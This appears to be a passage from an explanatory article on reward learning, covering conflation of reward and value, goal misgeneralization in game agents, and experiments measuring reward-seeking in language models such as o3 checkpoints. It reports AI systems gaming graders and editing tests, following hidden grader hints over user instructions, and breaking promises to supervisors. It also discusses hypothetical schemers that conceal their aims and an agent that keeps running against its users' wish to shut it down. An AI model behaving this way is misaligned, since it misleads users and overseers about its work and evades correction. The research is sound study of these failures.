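The agent can move or stay. In the common state, moving takes it to the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental state, moving always leads to the terminal state. The agent can stay in the common or instrumental state indefinitely, but from the terminal state it always returns to the common state. Its task is to maximise the long-run average reward per step.

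Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which the agent gets by staying in the instrumental state forever.

Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that is right except in the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1.

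| Plan | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

The proxy reward is 20 in the terminal state and 1 in the instrumental state, but the agent can collect the 20 only once in about 102 steps, while it can collect the 1 on every step. It therefore chooses the worst plan. The same happens with any proxy reward in the instrumental state above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward in the terminal state.

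### The degree of conflation

To say how far a proxy mixes up reward and value, we need values for a task that never ends and has no discounting. The sum of rewards is then usually infinite, so Marklund and colleagues use the *relative value*, which adds up how far each reward is above or below the best long-run average r∗:

V∗(s) = lim (γ → 1) E[Σₜ γᵗ(r(sₜ) − r∗) | start in s, act optimally]

Only differences between these values matter here, so we can set the common state's value to 0, which gives the instrumental state a value of 18.6 and the terminal state a value of 19.8. The instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is close to the highest.

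A proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, after rescaling by some c > 0 and shifting by some k, it is a weighted average of the two:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV∗

The weight β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, and with these values of M and ε, the agent prefers the worst plan when β exceeds about 0.06. When M is large and ε is small, this threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so a larger prize and a longer wait both lower it. With M = 200 and ε = 0.001, a β of 0.006 is enough to make the agent prefer the worst plan. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead the agent to the worst average of −1.

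### Why preference learning makes this mistake

Designers can make this mistake when they add bonuses for progress, as in the bicycle experiment. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

Learning the reward from people can introduce the same error. In the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that predicts their choices, using this model:

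P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the earlier choice formula for two options with λ = 1. A clip's *partial return* is the sum of the rewards within it, which leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends.

People don't judge clips only by the rewards inside them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only thing penalized in either clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, where the car is about to crash.

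Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the clip's last state to the rewards inside it:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

V stands for what the person expects to follow, whether or not they are right.

Suppose people choose in this way but the program assumes partial return. Take two clips of one step each, which start in the same state s and end in s' and s''. The person's preference depends on

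[r(s) + V(s')] − [r(s) + V(s'')] = V(s') − V(s'')

while the program explains it by

[r̂(s) + r̂(s')] − [r̂(s) + r̂(s'')] = r̂(s') − r̂(s'')

To fit the choices, the difference in learned reward between s' and s'' must equal the difference in value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if all the comparisons have this form and together link every state. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

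In the three-state example, the learned rewards are then 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the instrumental state earns 18.6 per step, while always moving earns (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38, so the agent stays. But a person comparing staying there with moving on to the terminal state would prefer moving on 77% of the time. The error comes entirely from how the program interprets the person's sensible choices. At ε = 0.01, this error occurs whenever M is above about 1.01, which covers nearly every case where the trip is worth making.

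### Bonuses that cancel

Potential shaping also uses values as rewards, but it leaves the best behaviour unchanged because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. In the workshop example, with the relative values as the potential and no discounting, shaping adds 18.6 when the agent enters the instrumental state and another 1.2 when it enters the terminal state, then subtracts 19.8 when it returns to the common state. These changes sum to zero, so a full round still earns 19. Staying in the instrumental state adds 18.6 − 18.6 = 0, so it still earns −1. A proxy that conflates reward and value adds the value of a good state on every step the agent spends there and never subtracts it.

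Whether preference learning is harmful therefore depends partly on whether people also take into account where a clip started. Knox and colleagues propose that they do, and that they judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has one possible result,

regret = V∗(first state) − [sum of rewards + V∗(last state)]

When outcomes are deterministic, a clip's regret is its first state's value minus its bootstrapped return, if the person's values are the optimal ones. Both models therefore make the same prediction about which of two clips a person will prefer if the clips start in the same state. When outcomes are random, regret instead adds up V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a) over the clip, so it ignores luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

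Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game with rewards stated in dollars. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a little on most moves. Over 1,812 comparisons, the regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss, so it is better but still rough. The clearer evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more. Partial return cannot explain that preference.

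If people do judge by regret, the standard method learns the *optimal advantage*, A∗(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Mistaking this for reward is less harmful than mistaking the value function for reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that using the optimal advantage as a reward is the same as potential shaping with Φ = V∗. In the corridor, it gives the shaped rewards worked out earlier, so the agent still walks to the exit.

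A learned advantage is only approximate, however, and one kind of error doesn't show up in the data. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction, but it can keep the agent in the corridor forever. An error of 0.12 is enough here. Knox and colleagues found this pattern in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They looked at loops, which are sequences of steps that end where they began. The agent tended to avoid ending the task if any loop had a positive total advantage, and to end it, whether or not it should, if every loop had a negative total. Of the 75 runs where using the advantage as a reward changed the agent's performance, 73 fitted this pattern.

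One partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task, when nothing happens, so that the comparisons include examples of a reward of 0. A simpler option is to skip the second stage of training and always take the action with the highest learned advantage, since an error that is the same for every action doesn't change which one ranks highest.

Knox and colleagues apply this argument to the chat models of 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT. People compared single replies, and training treated each reply as a separate task, ignoring the rest of the conversation. Ignoring the future this way is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, because an advantage already includes a reply's effect on what follows. The code is the same under both interpretations. The difference matters when an agent adds up scores over many steps, because adding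 up scores that behave like values counts the same future again at every step.

### Learned rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from human demonstrations and from a reward function fitted to human comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The researchers then stopped updating the reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their reward from the learned function rose while their actual score collapsed.

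In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to make the arrest. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as cases of mistaking value for reward, and a video of Montezuma's Revenge shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs. The agent in Private Eye sometimes did jump but missed the suspect, which suggests that near misses also earned a reward. They count this as a separate error.

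These games are good evidence that learned rewards can trap an agent at an instrumental goal, but weaker evidence that human foresight is the cause. In most of the experiments, apparently including these, the comparisons came from a program that had no foresight and preferred the clip with more true reward. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the trapping to the learned function placing rewards at slightly the wrong moment. Comparing whole clips shows which one contains more points but not at which step the agent earned them, so the learned function can easily give some of the credit to the moments just before a success.

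The experiments with human judges give more direct evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still rewarded apparent progress. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, which created "reward pits" where the agent repeated useless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges valued hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, the human comparisons led to better play than the program's comparisons did, probably because the judges' hints about progress happened to help.

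Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they had stopped updating the reward. When judges kept supplying new comparisons during training, they could mark down the useless behaviour as soon as it became common. This depends on the judges recognising the behaviour as useless, which is easier when an agent is stuck on a ladder than when it produces a long, technical piece of work.

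### How far does the result reach?

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflating value with reward. The environment must have high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose reward is well below average.

Changing the three-state example shows why both matter. If ε is 0.5, a round takes only 4 steps on average, and always moving earns a proxy reward of 21/4 = 5.25 per step, far more than the 1 for staying, so the same error is harmless. It is also harmless if the agent can't stay in the instrumental state, because there is nothing to exploit. The harm also depends on the true reward. If the instrumental state had a reward of 0 instead of −1, staying there would waste the agent's time but do no other harm.

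Tasks that end on success often meet the first condition. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might score each short success highly. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI would get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent whose users want it to shut down might be rewarded for steps towards shutting down, and so keep running to take more of them.

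These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. The definition of conflation also requires the proxy to mix reward and value in the same proportion in every state, which Marklund and colleagues say real learned rewards are unlikely to do. But in the example, the agent's choice depends mainly on the proxy reward in the instrumental state, and any error that raises that reward from −1 to above 0.2 has the same result. Conflation matters because it gives a reason to expect errors in the states where they do the most harm.

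### Learning the reward and the value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to people's choices, a reward r and a value V, and scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return. The data can separate the two functions because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. They prove that the r fitted this way represents the person's goals even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. The proof assumes that the person always imagines the future continuing in the same way and expects the effects of any one clip to fade.

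They compared this with the other two models by asking whether each would recover the person's goals from unlimited data.

| How people choose | Learning with partial return | Learning with advantage | Learning with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
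| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The middle row fails when the person's beliefs are false, because an advantage depends on both goals and beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly thinks leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. They will prefer clips in which the robot moves left into the wall, and the learned reward will favour that move.

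Marklund and Van Roy tested the two-function method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the 6,800 that Ibarz and colleagues used for an entire Atari game. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the method assumes, which real people would not.

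Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's expectations about the future then cancel out. This is easy to arrange on a grid, but two conversations or two pieces of software rarely end in the same state.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make people's choices fit the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on learned preferences.) The Atari judges rewarded progress despite their instructions, which suggests that telling people what to judge may not be enough.

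All these methods also assume that the designer has described the environment in terms that capture what people care about. Van Roy notes that people may have a different set of states in mind, in which case the program has to learn those states as well as the reward for each.

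## Do trained systems pursue their reward?

A trained agent in the corridor walks to the exit, where the reward is. It would walk the same way whether it was pursuing the exit, the reward, or something else in the same direction. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. Experiments with game-playing agents support part of this argument. Language models are a harder case because they have a concept of reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

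### What a reward does to a network

Turner's argument starts with how training uses reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for training a policy, updates the network's parameters θ after each action:

θ ← θ + ηG∇log π(a|s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, η is the step size, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of the action. Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter, θ, and bins a piece of litter with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. If it bins the litter and earns a return of 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With η = 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 0.62. The reward has changed the policy, but the new policy need not contain a representation of the reward.

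In a large network, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action. A robot about to bin some litter is probably working out where the litter is and how to grip it, so training strengthens those computations, and the robot comes to seek out litter. Turner argues that a robot would most readily come to seek reward if it already made some decisions to get reward, because training could then strengthen the computations behind those decisions.

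Now suppose the robot learns that its trainer issues rewards by pressing a button. The robot could press the button itself, but it would decide whether to do so based on its existing aims, which concern litter. It could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning. A robot that cares about litter therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid addictive drugs that they expect to enjoy.

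Theorems proving that certain algorithms converge to the best policy for the reward seem to contradict this, but they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which no agent in the real world would survive. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. In Mikulik's maze, where every exit door was red, selecting agents that reach the reward also selects agents that reach red objects.

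This reasoning refutes the claim that trained agents, by definition, pursue reward. It is less reliable for predicting what a trained agent will pursue, because the prediction depends on which computations the network already performs when training begins.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This test concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, and had not yet analysed how pretraining on text would change it. Turner also allowed that agents might care about reward a little, but not as their main aim.

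### Agents that act on reward

Some systems compute expected reward every time they act. The Go program AlphaZero searches through possible moves and chooses among them partly by its estimate of who will win, which is the expected reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, and a program returns the one that a learned reward function scores highest. Turner's argument doesn't cover systems like these. But they choose by predicted reward, so if the prediction is wrong, they can choose an option that gets less actual reward.

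A model-free algorithm can also produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often, and the levers occasionally swap. A network without memory may learn to pull the left lever, and if the levers swap after training stops, it keeps pulling left. But if the network has a memory and receives its recent rewards as an input, the same algorithm can train it to switch levers after a few failures, and it can still do this once its parameters are frozen.

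Bayes' rule gives the best moment to switch levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after a long run of wins the odds are 50 to 1 that left is better. Each failure on the left multiplies the odds that right is better by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After three failures the odds are 64 to 50 in favour of right, so the network should switch. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the training algorithm has produced a network that does its own learning.

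However, an agent that can observe its reward won't necessarily use that information. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and could observe its own past reward. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as the reward it observed fell further below zero.

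An agent that keeps learning may at any moment be pursuing something other than reward, but further training can correct it, so its behaviour still tends towards success as measured by reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, in a single endless run. Trees regrow faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so it learned to chop as fast as it could and cleared nearly all the trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time, but eventually learned to chop only when more than six trees remained.

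Reward predicted the agent's eventual behaviour, but not what it would do before then. In another version, trees could not regrow once the last one had gone. The agent drove them extinct, and further learning could not bring them back. Reward is a good guide to a continual learner's eventual behaviour only if the learner's earlier mistakes are reversible.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

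*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the clearest early evidence that agents can pursue something other than their reward. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

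Counting coins can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in plain view behind it.

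"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" gave the same return on every training level. The update depends on the return, not the designer's intent, so the outcome depended on which goal the network learned more easily. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent generalised far better, even though the difference in reward was tiny. If an agent that runs to the end picks up the coin by accident in 55.5% of the random levels, ignoring coins lowers its average return by only 10 × 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.09 out of 10 per level.

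The table gives four similar experiments, the first three by Langosco and colleagues and the last by Shah and colleagues.

| Source of reward | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| A yellow line in a maze | Line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
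| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Apples, with a penalty for monsters | Runs of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Runs of 200 steps, with the monsters soon gone | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |

In the second experiment, training didn't settle whether the colour or the shape mattered, so the agent's choice was arguably not a mistake. Collecting keys was an instrumental goal that the agent kept pursuing when it no longer needed them. The same happened with shields, but there the training data contained evidence against the wrong goal, since the agent sometimes earned reward from apples and never from shields. Agents that preferred shields still did well enough in short runs. Training on runs of 100 steps fixed the problem, because the agents then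 encountered situations without monsters.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's policy with its critic's value estimates. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached it. The policy was pursuing movement to the right, even though the critic valued the wall most and the reward was for the coin. Inferring this agent's goal from its value function would therefore have given the wrong answer, even after allowing for the difference between value and reward.

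*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. That would fit Turner's account, in which training strengthens only what helped the agent to act. But networks that learn from pixels to play one game have no concept of a reward signal, so these experiments can't show whether a system that has one would pursue reward.

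### Models that already know about graders

Before reinforcement learning, language models are trained on text that includes discussions of reinforcement learning. Turner later acknowledged that this removes one argument against expecting models to seek reward, since a model may already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

Such thoughts do occur. OpenAI found that during part of the reinforcement learning for its o3 model, the model reasoned more and more about how its environment was scored or overseen. This part of training aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI's researchers call this kind of reasoning "metagaming". *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, which takes a sceptical view of the transcripts, also contains a reminder that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very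 low over the same stretch of training. (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as rewriting a test instead of fixing the program.)

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to Turner's test. It gives the model an instruction along with a hint that the grader, the automated process that scores the output, rewards something else. In one example, the user asks for an odd number, a stray block of data indicates a reward for even ones, and the model answers 4. The late o3 checkpoint, a copy of the model saved near the end of this training, followed such hints more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. It followed them even when it had to decode them from an obscure programming language, and it still sometimes followed them when told that doing so would be misaligned. When told that humans would review its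 reasoning, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

But a model given such a hint may reason about whether the hint is the real instruction or whether the whole scenario is a test, as the late checkpoint did at great length. Its choices therefore depend on how it interprets the prompt as well as on the weight it gives to reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method that avoids this problem. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the user's wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what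 the grader and other parties prefer.

They did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that all take some claim for granted. The model tends to treat the claim as fact afterwards. The documents described what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, because the model might simply have copied any behaviour they described.

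The early experiments, which changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. For example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favours a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership agreed with the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to please users might copy the grader's preference because it took that preference as evidence of what users want.

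The final method therefore teaches each copy of a model that the grader and users have opposite preferences. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another learns the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. The table shows what three imaginary models would do.

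| Model | Comprehensions in the first copy | Comprehensions in the second copy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Follows the users | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Writes comprehensions out of habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues used three such choices of coding style, none with a right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. They used about 4,600 documents for each set of beliefs. Because rates near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to those limits, the researchers usually compared rates p and q by the difference in their log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

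They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers give several reasons, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. These explanations are plausible, but the result makes a single gap hard to interpret. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, because any bias in the documents affects both.

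The researchers then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from the capabilities training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more often than earlier ones, whichever party the grader was set against. When the choice was between two other parties, how often the models sided with one over the other changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to what they had read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and uncertain on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

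In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but then turns out to need that tool to finish the job. The documents place the grader and OpenAI's leadership on opposite sides of the choice between honesty and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
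|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed little. The checkpoint was able to keep its promise, and usually did when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents said the leadership preferred a finished job. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

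The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks where the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This agrees with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and choosing between comprehensions and loops gives a model no opportunity to cheat, so training to cheat had apparently made these models more attentive to the grader in general.

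Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked. Finding no gap in a new model could therefore mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

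### Is reward valued for itself?

As reports of reward hacking multiplied, people asked Turner whether the reports refuted the 2022 argument. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program so that it passes. The other is reward optimisation, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner considers almost all observed cases to be specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards tampering with its own reward, the model changed the reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

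A model's stated reasoning does not settle whether it pursues reward, either. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in the training text, seeking reward as a means to some further goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

The contrastive experiments partly address this reply. A habit of editing tests can't explain why a model changes how it writes lists when its beliefs about the grader change. The experiments also don't rely on the model's stated reasons. They show that beliefs about the grader partly control these models' behavior, which is more than specification gaming requires.

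These experiments don't show that the models value reward for itself. Højmark and colleagues chose a definition that includes models that please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification by further training. The experiments also don't match Turner's test well. A program with loops and a program with comprehensions both complete the task, so the model never has to give up the task for the reward. The promise experiment comes closer, because the late checkpoint usually left the job unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a model might also keep a promise for its own sake, and reading about honesty may have made this one more likely to do so.

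Turner has since made the forecast more precise. It would fail if standard reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. Writing code in the grader's favourite style doesn't count as influencing the signal. This second condition makes the test stricter than the 2022 version, which depended only on what the agent would choose. For example, a model that reliably gave an even number because the grader rewarded it, when the user had asked for an odd one, would be a reward optimiser under the 2022 test but not under the new one.

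A model that breaks promises whenever it thinks the grader would approve is unreliable whether it wants approval for its own sake or for some other purpose. The difference matters more for predicting what the model would do if nobody were grading it, or if it could take control of the grading.

### Which motives does training favour?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that a motive gains influence in training if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for each task whose tests pass, and the tests are wrong in 3 tasks out of 100. A model that wants reward scores 100. So does a schemer, a model that wants long-term power and behaves well in training to keep its influence. A patchwork of narrower motives, such as "pass the tests" in one kind of task and "please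 the reviewer" in another, can also score 100. A model that wants to write what the user asked for scores 97, because it won't write wrong code to pass a wrong test.

Training on these tasks can't separate the three motives that score 100, just as the original CoinRun levels couldn't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. It also pushes slightly against the motive the designers wanted, which scores 97, though that motive may survive because real training stops well short of the maximum. Which motive emerges depends on other things, such as which ones the model picked up from its original training text, which are simplest, and which need the least reasoning.

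Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, describes other goals a trained model might have. It might want a high return for its current action rather than a high reward for the whole episode. The two are equal for every action if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. Or the model might want its developers to deploy it, even if that meant less reward. To test for this, developers could offer a model real control over its own reward in an isolated setting. In theory, a reward-seeker would accept, while a model that wanted deployment would decline so as not to reveal itself. But a reward-seeker might not trust the offer, and training against models that accept might only teach them to decline.

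Variety in training may also matter. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from 2026, divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use skills specific to the task. If a share p of attempts involves reasoning about reward, and the two kinds earn r and l on average, the expected reward is

pr + (1 − p)l

Suppose p = 0.01, r = 0.6 and l = 0.4. Training increases expected reward by raising p and by improving the specific skill, which raises l. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, with p and l measured in log-odds, the gradient for p is p(1 − p)(r − l), or about 0.002, and the gradient for l is (1 − p)l(1 − l), or about 0.24. The specific skill therefore improves about 120 times faster than p rises at the start, which removes the advantage of thinking about reward before the habit can spread.

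Training on many kinds of task changes this balance. If the habit of thinking about reward carries over from every task to every other, and specific skills don't carry over at all, the pushes on p add up to equal the push on each skill at about 120 tasks, or about 1,200 if p starts at 0.001. This may help explain why reward-seeking would appear in language models that train on a wide variety of problems and not in an agent that plays only CoinRun. However, this explanation assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage at first and carries over better than other skills, and nobody has measured either for a large model.

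Teaching a model better motives before reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily preserve those motives. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then put them through reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. The models still learned to hack, and giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

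### What is known about released models?

Most of the direct evidence about o3 comes from checkpoints that the public never used. The released o3 followed the hints in the toy environment less often than the late checkpoint did, so safety training probably helped. But it often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so part of the improvement may come from learning when to behave well. The researchers who ran the experiment and some readers disagree about how large that part is.

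Other released models show signs of attending to grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader and suppressed it, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's result alone because it shows that the model used the representation. It still doesn't show that the model would favour the grader over its users if their wishes conflicted.

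Reasoning about oversight is also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Højmark and colleagues point out in their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them.

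Researchers have firmly established that training a system on a correct reward doesn't guarantee that it learns the intended goal, and that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. They don't yet know how common this responsiveness is among released models on long tasks, or how much of it safety training removes. They also can't yet tell whether a model that seeks its grader's approval does so for its own sake or as a means to something else.

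## How are the goals of a trained language model inferred?

The developers of a language model have the reward function and usually a copy of the network from before the training, so they know far more about how it learned than an observer could know about how a person or an animal did. But the CoinRun experiments showed that knowing the reward isn't enough to tell what a network learned to pursue. Outsiders often don't know even the reward. Both groups have to infer the goal from what the model writes or from the activity inside it.

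### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The transition probabilities are then trivial, because choosing a token adds it to the text. The reward typically arrives once, when the answer is complete.

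Treating a whole answer as a single action is often simpler. Each prompt is then a state, and each run lasts one step. This ignores how the user will reply, which nobody can predict exactly.

### The reward implicit in a tuned model

When developers tune a model on human preferences, they usually want it to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, often the same network before this tuning. For a prompt x and answers y, the tuned policy π maximises

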